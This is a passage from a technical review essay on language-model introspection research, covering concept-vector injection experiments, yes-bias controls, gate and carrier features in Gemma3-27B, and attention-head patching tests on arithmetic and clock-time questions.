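In runs without an injection, neither model ever claimed to detect an injected thought in itself, even when the transcript showed it replying "Blood." for no apparent reason. But when the transcript showed *another* model replying "Blood.", Qwen concluded in 58% of cases that somebody had injected a thought into that model, and Llama did so in 29%. Both models can therefore treat an odd word as evidence of an injection, but they didn't do so when asked about themselves, so an odd-looking transcript is not enough to explain the first-person detections.

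### Ending the injection before the reply

If the injection continues while the model writes, it pushes the model towards words related to the concept. Lederman and Mahowald removed this push in a third experiment by injecting only while Qwen processed the prompt. Detection hardly changed, so Qwen's "yes" depended on information already present when the reply began. But Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often, especially when the injection was at a middle or late layer. At those layers, much of the correct naming in the first experiment came from steering during the reply.

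In the fourth experiment, Lederman and Mahowald counted the words in the reply before the model first named its guess. They ran four more repetitions with injections at layers 20 to 35, where Qwen says "apple" most often. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Correct names came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words at layer 35. This fits a model that guesses something common unless steering has had time to move its guess towards the injected concept. Correct names were also rare and erratic. Only 9 of the 6,568 combinations of concept, layer and strength produced the right name in every repetition.

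Each of these results has other possible explanations, but together they make a good case that detection does not require the model to have the specific concept available for its answer. They don't show what detection depends on, which might be a signal that something is out of place or just a tendency to say yes.

### Would a steered model say yes to anything?

Lindsey tested whether injection makes the model more likely to say "yes" in general by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that it normally answers "no". The injections did not increase the number of "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the test with 20 questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Qwen answered "no" to 18 of them without steering, and with steering only one of those 18 rose above 3% "yes". That question was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?",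 which reached 22.7% and seems related to the apples mentioned earlier.

These questions don't mention injected thoughts, though, and the setting affects the answers. Lederman and Mahowald also kept the researcher's explanation of the experiment and asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always said no without steering, but said yes in up to 16.3% of trials when steered. For a question about having hands, the figure was 29%.

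Lederman and Mahowald describe the effect for the cow as far smaller than the 30–60% rate at which Qwen detected real injections under the same conditions. That is fair, but the figure for hands is almost 30%. A general tendency to say yes could therefore account for a substantial part of the detection rate, perhaps as much as half of the 53.9% peak. This explanation would resemble the answer reading, since the injection would promote the word "yes" without the model detecting anything unusual.

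In a further control, Lederman and Mahowald gave Qwen a transcript in which a researcher put the detection question to "another AI model", and asked Qwen whether that model had received an injected thought. They injected the vector into Qwen itself. If steering makes ordinary text look strange to Qwen, or just makes it say yes, Qwen should report an injected thought as often for the other model as for itself.

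When concepts were injected at early layers of Qwen, the first-person rate was much higher than the rate for the other model, by as much as 51 percentage points at layer 25 and the greatest strength. (In Llama the largest gap was 15 points.) But at layers 65 to 75 the rate for the other model rose steeply to match the first-person rate, and exceeded it at the greatest strengths. Correct naming also peaked in this range, at layer 70. So the model appears best at identifying the concept at the layers where its detections are hardest to distinguish from a general effect of steering.

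Lederman and Mahowald first took the gap at early layers as evidence that Qwen has direct access to its internal states, but they have since become less confident. The prompt about the other model was longer than the original, so they wrote equally long prompts that presented the transcript as a conversation with "yourself". With these prompts, detection at early layers fell to about the level for the other model, so prompt length had caused much of the gap.

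Lederman and Mahowald also tried a short prompt about a second participant called "Chat". Steered Qwen reported injected thoughts in Chat far more often than in the other model in the long prompt, though often still less than in itself. The remaining gap gives some support to direct access, but they note that the results are very sensitive to the prompt. The revision doesn't affect the split between detection and naming, which rests on the other experiments. If anything, a signal that leads Qwen to report an injection in Chat seems even less specific than one that doesn't identify the concept.

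### One correlation with two opposite conclusions

Questions with obvious answers can hide yes-bias when used as controls. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 1 in 100,000, an injection could multiply the odds of "yes" by 80 and the probability would still be below 0.1%. The same increase could change the answer to a more open question. Comparing the scores that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" before it converts them into probabilities is therefore better.

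In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) did this for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They injected vectors at the tokens of one sentence and asked the model whether it had detected a thought there. They measured how far the injection shifted the score for "YES" relative to "NO", then repeated the measurement with control questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" The table gives the average shifts for some of the layers they tested.

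| Injection layer | Shift on the detection question | Shift on control questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 16 | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 |

Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999 and differed by only 0.01 on average. Apparent detection in this model was therefore only a general shift in its yes/no answers. The shift was towards "yes" only in the early layers, and from layer 8 onwards the average shift was towards "no". Even the strongest injection at layer 0, which moved the balance by 3.19, didn't overcome the model's initial preference of 3.96 for "NO". The result deserves replication because answers to differently worded questions shifted by surprisingly similar amounts.

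Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) report the 0.999 correlation twice in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* and draw opposite conclusions from it. In the main text they conclude that bias explains the whole effect, but in an appendix they conclude that the model's "yes" answers reflect "genuine sensitivity" to the injection. The appendix describes a different test, with other layers, much stronger injections and the question of whether 1 + 1 = 3, but gives the same correlation and the same average of −0.006 ± 0.033.

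The main text's interpretation is more convincing, and the appendix's conclusion looks like a mistake. A correlation of 0.999 means that the control moves in step with the detection question, which is what a general bias would produce. A control that always moved a tenth as far would also correlate perfectly, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that the shifts are equal. But the main text defines −0.006 as the average difference between the shifts, which is so close to zero that no part of the shift is left for detection to explain. The appendix gives −0.006 as the average balance between "yes" and "no" on the control question, which would mean that the model favored the two answers about equally when asked whether 1 + 1 = 3.

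The finding may not carry over to larger models. Lederman and Mahowald examined what Qwen3-235B and Llama 405B would answer at intermediate layers, using the *logit lens*, which converts the residual stream at a given layer directly into token scores. On trials where the models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without the injection, before the late layers lowered it. On the unrelated questions, injections lowered the ratio. So in these models the increase in "yes" is at least partly specific to being asked about an injection.

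In *Detecting the Disturbance*, even Llama 3.1 8B did well on questions that a general bias can't answer. When asked which of ten sentences had received an injection, it was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing. It also picked the more strongly injected of two sentences with up to 83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Both abilities depended on injections in the first few layers. Neither task requires knowing which concept was injected, so the model could solve both with a signal that only marks a sentence as unusual or disturbed.

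### Evidence that a model can tell which concept it was

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) present the main opposing evidence. They mostly studied Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model specialised in programming. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of the conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection. The model could therefore rely only on what attention retrieved from its earlier activations.

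When asked whether it had detected an injected thought, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a language model might have access to its earlier states, these probabilities were 0.8% and 39.9%, an 82-fold increase in the odds of "yes". On obvious factual questions, the probability of "yes" shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, which for the reason given above is weak evidence against a general bias. Questions on which the model was undecided, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better control, because an 82-fold increase in the odds would take "yes" from 50% to about 99%. On these questions, the probability shifted by at most 8.0 points. However, it shifted by up to 25.8 points on questions about which people often hold misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, and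 under some prompts it shifted more on these than on the question about injections.

To test identification, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They shuffled the list between trials and used the logit lens to read the model's answer two layers before the end, where it was most accurate. They then calculated the *mutual information* between the injected concept and the answer, which is how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the concept, measured in bits. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so identifying one of nine concepts with certainty would take log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The model's answers carried 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it, the latter roughly equivalent to narrowing nine concepts down to between four and five. The best of their 24 prompts reached 1.66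 bits.

A signal that was the same for every concept would carry zero bits, so some specific content must have survived. But it was very uneven across the concepts, as these results for the prompt with 1.05 bits show:

| Injected concept | Model chose it when injected | Model chose it on average over all injections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
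| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

"Programming" and "truth" made up three quarters of all answers. They may be this model's equivalent of "apple", although the model gave them even more often when they were correct. For the other seven concepts (including creativity and music, which the table leaves out), the model was right about 10% of the time on average, which is roughly chance. Some content still came through for love and fear, which the model chose far more often when they were injected.

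Lederman and Mahowald reply that steering itself raises the probability of the concept, so finding the concept in the model's predictions shows that the effects of steering persist, not that the model detected the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The model had to answer with a number from a shuffled list, so it couldn't succeed just by being more likely to write "programming". But a lingering representation of programming could still make that item stand out, whether or not the model had detected an injection.

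It is also unclear how noticing an injection relates to identifying the concept. Across the 24 prompts, the mutual information correlated at 0.68 with the probability of "yes" under injection, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take as a sign of a common capacity. But a prompt can also raise that probability by making the model say "yes" more often whether or not a concept was injected, and mutual information was highest where detection was no better than chance. The correlations in two larger models, 0.23 and 0.19, were not significant.

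The two findings are compatible. The residual stream can retain much information about the concept, as Lindsey's "bread" experiment also suggests, while the answer to "did you detect anything?" depends mostly on something less specific. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got a result consistent with this when they falsely told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights and asked whether it could detect that. The results were similar to those from a prompt that described the intervention accurately, so the model apparently couldn't tell what kind of intervention it had undergone.

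### A shared signal or any disturbance

A model that reports an injection regardless of which concept was injected could be responding to a signal that many concepts share (the salience reading) or to any large enough change (the disturbance reading). Lederman and Mahowald injected only concept vectors, so their results can't distinguish the two readings. A model that says "apple" after an injection of "volcanoes" might also say it after an injection of random numbers.

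Other experiments suggest that a vector's length alone isn't enough for the model to notice it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced their concept vectors with random noise of the same length, and the probability of "yes" barely moved. Lindsey found that concept vectors worked well on Opus 4.1 at strength 2, but random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8. Even then the model noticed only 9 out of 100, compared with 20% for concept vectors. The real gap is probably wider, because the 20% counts only cases where the model also named the concept correctly, and random vectors have no correct name.

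Lindsey also injected concept vectors with their signs reversed. A reversed vector has no obvious meaning, but it lies along the same line as the original. At strength 4, the model noticed reversed vectors about as often as ordinary concept vectors, and it named words with no clear pattern, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". So the model can notice an injection that doesn't represent a recognisable concept. The injection may only have to move the activations along a direction that the model uses. A random vector mostly points in directions along which a model's activations hardly vary, and changes in those directions may have little effect on later layers.

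Training results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, a 1-billion-parameter Llama learned to identify which of ten sentences had received an injection. Training with concept vectors raised its average accuracy on new concepts from 9.6% to 60.6%, while training with random noise raised it only to 14.9%. If concepts and noise produced the same internal signal, training on noise should have transferred to concepts. The results for Llama 8B are less usable because the main text and appendix give different scores for the same noise training.

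The evidence therefore favours the view that models detect a signal many concepts share, rather than one that any disturbance produces. But the comparison with random noise may exaggerate the difference if models miss noise only because they are insensitive to its directions. A stricter control would inject the difference between the activations for two ordinary texts, scaled to the same length as the concept vectors. This vector would lie among the directions the model normally uses but would not represent any single concept. If models noticed it as often as the "volcanoes" vector, detection would require only an unexpected change in those directions, and many concepts could trigger it through the same circuit.

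## How many different concepts feed one "something is unusual" signal

If very different concepts all lead a model to report an injection, their effects must meet somewhere between the injection and the answer. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the meeting point in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They mostly studied Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers, and used Lindsey's procedure with 500 concepts, injected at layer 37. On average the model reported an injection in 38.2% of trials with one, and it never did so in trials without one. (That holds for trials numbered 1 to 10. When the prompt said "Trial 30", the model reliably reported apples.)

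### Carriers and gates

Besides attention, each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a block that processes every token position separately. An MLP's individual units, or neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Macar and colleagues therefore used a *transcoder*, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) describe in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. It is a separately trained approximation of an MLP that builds the output from a small number of active features:

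MLP output ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 in *Gemma Scope 2*, and the versions used here have about 262,000 features per layer. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the output. Its activation a measures how strongly it responds.

Macar and colleagues first calculated how much each feature directly pushes the model towards "Yes" or "No". They call the 200 features that push hardest towards "No" *gates*. Most gates lie in layers 45 to 61. In ordinary text, the main gate, in layer 45, responds to words that come just before an emphatic "no", as in "a resounding NO".

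This gate is most active when there is no injection. Its activation falls as the researchers add or subtract more of the concept vector, so a plot of activation against injection strength forms an upside-down V. The gate therefore tracks how far the model's activations have moved from normal, in either direction.

A single transcoder feature can't produce this shape alone, because its encoder measures the input along one direction. As the injection goes from strongly negative to strongly positive, the feature's response can rise or fall, but it can't peak in the middle. Two earlier features can produce the peak together. In a simplified version, x is the injection strength, one feature responds to positive x, the other responds to negative x, and both suppress the gate:

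gate = max(0, b − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)) = max(0, b − |x|)

If b is 3, the gate's activation is 3 without an injection, 1 when x is 2 or −2, and 0 when x is above 3 or below −3.

Macar and colleagues call the earlier features *evidence carriers*. They looked for features that become more active as the injection gets stronger and whose decoder vectors point against a gate's encoder vector, so that their activity suppresses the gate. They found hundreds of thousands, mostly in the first layers after the injection. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to many concepts, including several for interjections and informal transitions.

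So an injected concept activates carriers, the carriers suppress the gates, and the model no longer defaults to answering "No". This default seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The base model, which lacks that training, has a much weaker upside-down V and reports an injection about equally often whether or not there is one.

### Turning the gates back up

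In these experiments, "ablating" a feature means resetting it to the activation it has without an injection. For a gate, that usually means turning it back up. The table shows the results of doing this in runs with an injection. To measure naming separately, the researchers started the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and let the model name the concept.

| Reset to its value without an injection | Detection | Correct naming |
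| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 gates | 39.5% → 10.1% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| 441,000 evidence carriers | 38.6% → 13.8% | 57.7% → 38.3% |

Resetting the gates removed about three quarters of the detections but only a fifth of the correct names. The injection continues while the model writes, so later layers can still read the concept without the gates. Resetting the carriers removed a third of the correct names, which suggests the carriers hold more information about the concept than the gates.

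The reverse test patched features from injected runs into runs without an injection. Patching the gates raised detection to at most 25.1%, and patching all the carriers raised it to only about 10.5%. In the gate test, the model sometimes reported an injected thought when only the gates came from an injected run.

Selecting features close to the output is not enough to produce this result. Macar and colleagues chose the gates for their direct effect on "No", but the same method also gave them 200 features that push towards "Yes", and resetting those had no measurable effect on detection. This counts against the version of the answer reading in which turning up the gates was bound to produce "No" because of how they were chosen. The gates could still represent a general habit of saying "no", with nothing in them about anomalies. Patching them into runs with unrelated yes/no questions would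 help to settle this.

The transcoder is another possible weakness, since its features may not match what the model itself computes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting points and found that most of the features that reappeared in both matched a single neuron. These single-neuron features account for more than half of all feature activity in late layers, where the gates are, but much less in early layers. A different transcoder might therefore give a rather different set of carriers.

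Macar and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't use the transcoder. When they replaced the whole output of the layer-45 MLP with its average from runs without an injection, detection fell from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer. Causal tests like this matter because an injection leaves traces whether or not a model uses them. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to find which of nine sentences had received an injection. Even in a 32-billion-parameter network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they shuffled the labels.

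### Why one "yes" direction is not enough

A simpler explanation is that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes the model say "yes". To test it, Macar and colleagues divided the concepts at a detection rate of 32%, which gave 242 detected and 258 undetected concepts. Let d be the direction from the average undetected vector to the average detected one, scaled to length 1. Each concept vector v then has a part along d and a remainder r at right angles to it:

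v = (v · d)d + r

If detection depended only on a concept vector's component along d, replacing that component in a detected concept with the one from an undetected concept should make the detected concept undetectable, and swapping the rest of the two vectors should not affect detection.

| Part along d comes from | Remainder comes from | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| detected concept | detected concept | 66.1% |
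| undetected concept | detected concept | 39.0%, 32.8% |
| detected concept | undetected concept | 44.4%, 34.2% |
| undetected concept | undetected concept | 8.8% |

(The middle rows have two results because the researchers made the exchanges twice, once starting from the detected concepts and once from the undetected ones.) Both parts matter about equally.

Detection could still depend on a single direction that only partly aligns with d, since both d and the remainder would then contain part of the signal. Macar and colleagues repeated the test with the direction that best predicted detection in a regression, and the remainder mattered even more. Exchanging the remainder reduced detection from 65.3% to 31.6%, while exchanging the part along that direction reduced it only to 49.6%. But with 500 concepts and 5,376 numbers per vector, the regression could only roughly estimate the best direction.

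Their other test is stronger because it applies to every direction at once. Suppose the model reports an injected vector v whenever w · v exceeds some threshold, where w is a fixed direction. The threshold must be above zero, since the model reports nothing when v is zero. If w · v exceeds the threshold, then w · (−v) is negative and can't exceed it. Macar and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of detected concepts, A and B, and injected both A − B and B − A. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs of undetected concepts.

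Carriers that respond to opposite signs and suppress the same gate can produce the 23.3%, which no single linear direction can. The average that the researchers subtracted from both vectors cancels out in A − B, so the vector is the difference between the model's activations for two ordinary prompts rather than a representation of one concept. The model can therefore report an injected thought when there is no single thought to name. The low figure for undetected pairs shows that not every such difference leads to such a report.

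### Garlic but not silk

The signal responds to some concepts far more than others, which might be surprising if it meant only "something is unusual". The model detected garlic in 100% of trials, chocolate in 99% and trees in 97%, but it never detected silk, mirrors or irony. Of the 500 concepts, it detected 55 at least 90% of the time and 63 not at all. Vector length doesn't explain this variation, since it had a weak negative correlation with detection (−0.15).

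The content of the vectors explains much more. A regression using the concept vectors predicted 44.4% of the variation in detection rates, and one using the activity of 4,500 features in later layers predicted 62.4%. The direction d, which separates detected from undetected concepts, promotes words such as "facts" and "knowledge" over "confused" and "ambiguous". Prompts about code and concrete objects score high on d, while prompts about the model's own identity score low. Macar and colleagues suggest that factual concepts stand out more when they appear out of context.

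This complicates the salience reading but doesn't refute it, because a signal can depend on content without transmitting it. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, while naming one of 500 equally likely concepts takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. Garlic and chocolate may suppress the gates for different reasons, but a later layer that receives only the suppressed gates' output can't distinguish the two concepts.

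Comparing only two donors could easily mislead a researcher. If an activation from a garlic text changed the output and one from a silk text did not, the researcher would naturally conclude that the patch carries the concept of garlic. An activation from a chocolate text would show that this is wrong if it changed the output in the same way. A cross-category test therefore needs many donor categories, and one donor's failure to change the output is weak evidence that a patch is specific.

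In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar arrangement in smaller models from three families. They injected a concept at one of ten token positions and asked the model to identify the position or say that there had been no injection. One group of attention heads (the separate units that make up the attention component), which they call gate heads, mainly affected whether the model reported any position. Another group, which they call router heads, had only one or two heads per model and mainly affected which position the model reported.

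They then patched both groups into a run without an injection, taking the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in only 3 to 5%, compared with 1 to 4% for each of the other eight positions. So the signal that leads the models to report a change transfers between injections and carries very little information about location.

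The gate heads still responded better to some concepts than to others. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that the models located well with concepts they located badly. The main change in what the gate heads could attend to was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the well-located concepts, but the heads responded to it 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. The difference came more from the heads' response to the change than from its size. Macar and colleagues found no single attention head or attention layer that mattered much for detection in Gemma3-27B. But they tested one head or layer at a time, whereas Zou and colleagues patched 32 gate heads together, chosen from a range of middle layers.

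### A constant vector that improves naming

Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector to improve the model's reports, and added it to the MLP output in every trial, with or without an injection. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on the other 100. Adding it at layer 29 raised detection by 74.7 percentage points, still with no false positives. The rate at which the model both detected an injection and named the right concept rose by 54.7 points.

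The vector is the same for every concept, so it carries no information about whether the concept is garlic, or even whether there was an injection. It can still help the model answer correctly. Suppose the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" is −10 without an injection and −3 with one. The model answers "No" both times. If the vector adds 5, the differences become −5 and +2, so the model correctly answers "No" without an injection and "Yes" with one.

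The vector's contents fit this explanation. It includes a general push towards "yes", most visible in layers 33 to 36, and the main gate is less active when the vector is present. The improvement is also narrow. The vector roughly halved the length of the model's answers to some reasoning questions, and the rate at which the model recognised that someone else had written part of its reply fell from 36.3% to 16.1%. Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector mainly makes the model more assertive in its reports about itself.

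On the two patch scores, this is generic gain with no content transfer, because the model names more concepts correctly after an intervention that contains no information about them. An increase in correct names therefore doesn't show by itself that the added activation carried the concept.

### Many vectors turning towards one direction

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report injections. The best model detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts and named the right concept in 71.2%. They then studied how the injected vectors change as they pass through one of the models, Gemma 2 9B.

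At each layer, they subtracted the activation without an injection from the activation with one. They averaged these differences at the final layer to get a shared direction, then measured its cosine similarity to the differences for 18 new concepts. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It rose steadily from about 0.2 at the injection layer to about 0.75 at the final layer. The square of the cosine is the share of a vector's squared length along the shared direction, so that share grew from about 4% to 56%. The rest can carry information about the specific concept, which the model needs to name it.

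To test whether the transformed vector causes detection, Fonseca Rivera and Africa fitted a formula that uses the original concept vector to predict the final-layer difference. They then added its predictions at the final layer, skipping the layers in between.

| Added at the final layer | Probability of reporting an injection |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.348 |
| Predicted difference | 0.503 |
| Original concept vector | 0.326 |
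| Random vector of the same length | 0.309 |

A normal injection at the earlier layer gave 0.502, so the original vector has to pass through the later layers, or an imitation of them, before it can trigger a report.

The vectors' final similarity is less surprising, since a model that reports every injection in similar words must have similar activations at the final layer. For "anger", the predicted difference raised the score for "Yes" by 95.8 and lowered the score for "No" by 155.9, so the shared direction there seems to represent mostly the answer. The vectors' gradual turn towards it in the preceding layers is more informative. The untrained model transforms the vectors in a comparable way but towards a different direction, so training may have redirected an existing process.

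Fonseca Rivera and Africa argue that their models respond to particular directions and are not general anomaly detectors. Gemma correctly rejected 94% of random vectors, but an eighth of its detection training set was meant to consist of random vectors labeled as no injection, so it had learned to ignore them. Better evidence comes from concept vectors that they built by several methods and scaled to the same length. The model detected 64 to 96% of vectors from methods whose results had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more with the training vectors, and at most 9% from methods with a similarity below 0.3.

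### Odd prompts and pure noise

An odd prompt can also produce the same report. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compared injections with prompts that told the model it was obsessed with some concept. When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing unusual, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often described the odd prompts as injections. When the researchers added a choice for manipulation through the prompt, those two models and Gemma-3-27B all failed to reliably distinguish injections from odd prompts. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are sensitive to irregularity in general. The mistake may be reasonable, though, because telling a model it is obsessed with bread probably changes its activations in some of the same ways as injecting a "bread" vector.

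Strong enough noise can also trigger the signal. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* that, without a disturbance, no model answered "Yes" more than 12.6% of the time. With the strongest random noise, most models did so at least 95.9% of the time. This differs from the results of Lindsey and of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, whose models mostly failed to detect random vectors of the same length as their concept vectors. Measuring the gates in Gemma3-27B under increasingly strong noise would show whether noise and concept vectors work in the same way. If noise suppresses the same gates, a concept vector may simply be a more efficient way to disturb the model.

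## Attention heads patched between arithmetic, time and comparison questions

Arithmetic is useful for testing whether patching transfers specific content, because a researcher can say in advance exactly what a patched model should answer. Quirke used arithmetic and similar questions to test attention heads that seemed to handle some computation, such as adding hours to a clock time. He checked whether the heads' outputs could make a model do that computation in a prompt that asked for a different one. None of the heads he tested did so cleanly.

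### Four kinds of evidence about a head

Quirke used a Qwen, a Llama and a Mistral model, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and five families of short questions: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits (such as odd or prime), the order of dates, and clock times. He separates four findings that researchers often run together:

- The model needs the head. Setting the head's output to zero lowers the score of the right answer in one family more than in the others.
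- The head's output contains readable information. A simple classifier can tell from it what the question asks for.
- Restoring the head's original output, at some or all of the tokens, repairs the damage in the same prompt.
- The head's output moves the computation. Copied into another prompt, it makes the model do what the donor prompt asked for.

Readable information about the question family is common, since randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well as Quirke's selected heads did. This information can also be too general to identify the operation. In Mistral, a classifier reading the five heads selected for comparison questions identified the question family 91.3% of the time. But the leading head revealed which comparison the question asked for (largest, smallest, middle, closest or farthest) only 4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.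 For the order of dates, the leading head distinguished "before" from "after" 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Patching heads that encode the question family but not the specific operation could hardly transfer that operation to another prompt.

### Clock times in Qwen

The evidence from Qwen's clock-time questions looked convincing before the last test. Setting the five selected heads to zero lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, leaving about 15% of its original probability (e^−1.875 ≈ 0.15). The drop was at most 0.486 nats in every other question family.

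The most important of the five heads is in the model's first layer. Restoring its output over the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the position where the model produces its answer repaired only 6%. The head therefore acts while the model processes the question, which is when we would expect the model to identify the operation as addition or subtraction.

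Quirke then copied the head's output from prompts that add hours into prompts that subtract them. This raised the log-probability of the donor prompt's answer by 1.209 nats, more than tripling its probability. Without a further control, this result would suggest that the patch transfers addition.

The control used donors that asked for the same computation as the target, so the patch had no new operation to bring. The score rose by 1.338. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, recommends splitting such an effect into a generic part, which any comparable donor would produce, and a part that depends on the variable under study:

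specific effect = effect of the real donor − effect of the control donor

Here the difference is 1.209 − 1.338 = −0.129, which leaves no effect to attribute to addition. With all five heads it is 1.328 − 1.600 = −0.272. Quirke also found that impossible times and wrongly formatted answers gained along with the donor's answer, and concluded that the patch transfers the donor prompt's context in general. This is plausible because the head is in the first layer. No earlier layer has processed the tokens, so the head can read only the tokens themselves, and copying its output across the whole prompt brings in a blend of the donor's words.

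### What the controls keep fixed

In an invented example, the target question is "What time is it 3 hours before 8?", and the correct answer is 5. The table shows what the model should answer if the patch carries only the donor's operation or only the donor's final answer.

| Donor | Role | If the operation moves | If the answer moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 hours after 8 (= 11) | the real test | 11 | 11 |
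| 4 hours before 3 (= 11) | same-computation control | 5 | 11 |
| 3 hours after 2 (= 5) | same-answer control | 11 | 5 |
| the target itself | same-prompt control | 5 | 5 |

The real test can't distinguish the two explanations, because 11 is both the donor's answer and the sum of the target's own numbers. The donor and target share an operation in the same-computation control and an answer in the same-answer control. They are identical in the same-prompt control, so any effect there means the patching procedure itself disturbs the model. A patch that carries broad context can change the scores in each of the first three rows.

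These controls match the donor to the target, as in Quirke's glossary. His appendix describes them more loosely and could be read to mean that the control donor shares the *original donor's* computation. That would undermine the clock-time result, since a second addition prompt should raise the score just as much if addition transfers. The gains for impossible and badly formatted answers support his conclusion under either reading.

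For comparison questions in Mistral, real donors reduced the rate at which the right answer came first from 73.0% to 64.5%, and same-answer donors, used as a control, reduced it from 72.5% to 60.0%. A patch that carried only the answer should not have lowered the rate in the control. Transferring the operation could also cause this fall, but a general effect is more likely, because when Quirke patched only the leading head, donors with the same comparison shifted the balance towards the donor's answer by 0.279, compared with 0.236 for real donors.

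### Scores that move without changing the answer

A rise in the donor's score is weak evidence if the model's answer stays the same. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 90% and the donor's answer 1%. A rise of 1.209 nats raises the donor's answer to about 3%, and the model still answers correctly. Eftekharizadeh distinguishes the probabilities at one position, which reflect even tiny effects, from the text the model writes, which changes only when a different token becomes the most likely. A patch can therefore shift the probabilities without changing the text.

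Quirke came closest to a positive result with a few directions in the output of one Qwen head in layer 14, which seemed to carry information about comparisons. Adding them at layer 18 with strengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 raised the donor's answer by 0.067, 0.127 and 0.222 nats. But the same-answer controls moved by similar amounts, and the effect of a nonspecific push would also grow with strength, so the steady rise does not show that the directions transferred specific content.

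Patching changed none of the answers to ten questions chosen because the model was nearly undecided, but few changes were to be expected. The gaps between the competing answers ran up to 1.25 nats and the strongest patch usually closed only 0.237 nats, so about two of the ten answers would have changed if the gaps were evenly spread.

Several other heads repaired their own prompts almost perfectly and had next to no effect elsewhere:

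| Model and questions | Layer of the head | Damage repaired | Change in the donor's answer (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, digits | 0 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | 6 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

Qwen's head in the clock-time case moved the scores for reasons unrelated to addition, while these heads barely moved them or moved them in the wrong direction. The model may need these heads to process the prompt properly but not use them to select an operation.

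### Could the test have found a portable computation?

Quirke ran positive controls, where he knew specific content was present, because a failed transfer means little if the method could not have detected a successful one. One control used a function vector, a steering vector built from head outputs on worked examples of a task. It raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% on prompts that did not specify which comparison to make, but the rate stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. The method can therefore supply an instruction that the prompt leaves out, but the head patches had the harder task of overriding a stated one.

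For the other positive control, Quirke trained a tiny two-layer model from three random starting points to add and subtract modulo 10. All three versions learned the task perfectly, but only one held the chosen operation in a compact form at the token that specified it. In that version, pushing the activation towards the other operation raised the rate of the intended answer from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest control push of the same length. This shows that an override is possible, but the signal was in the residual stream of a toy model, so it doesn't show that patching a single head in a large model would reveal an operation stored there.

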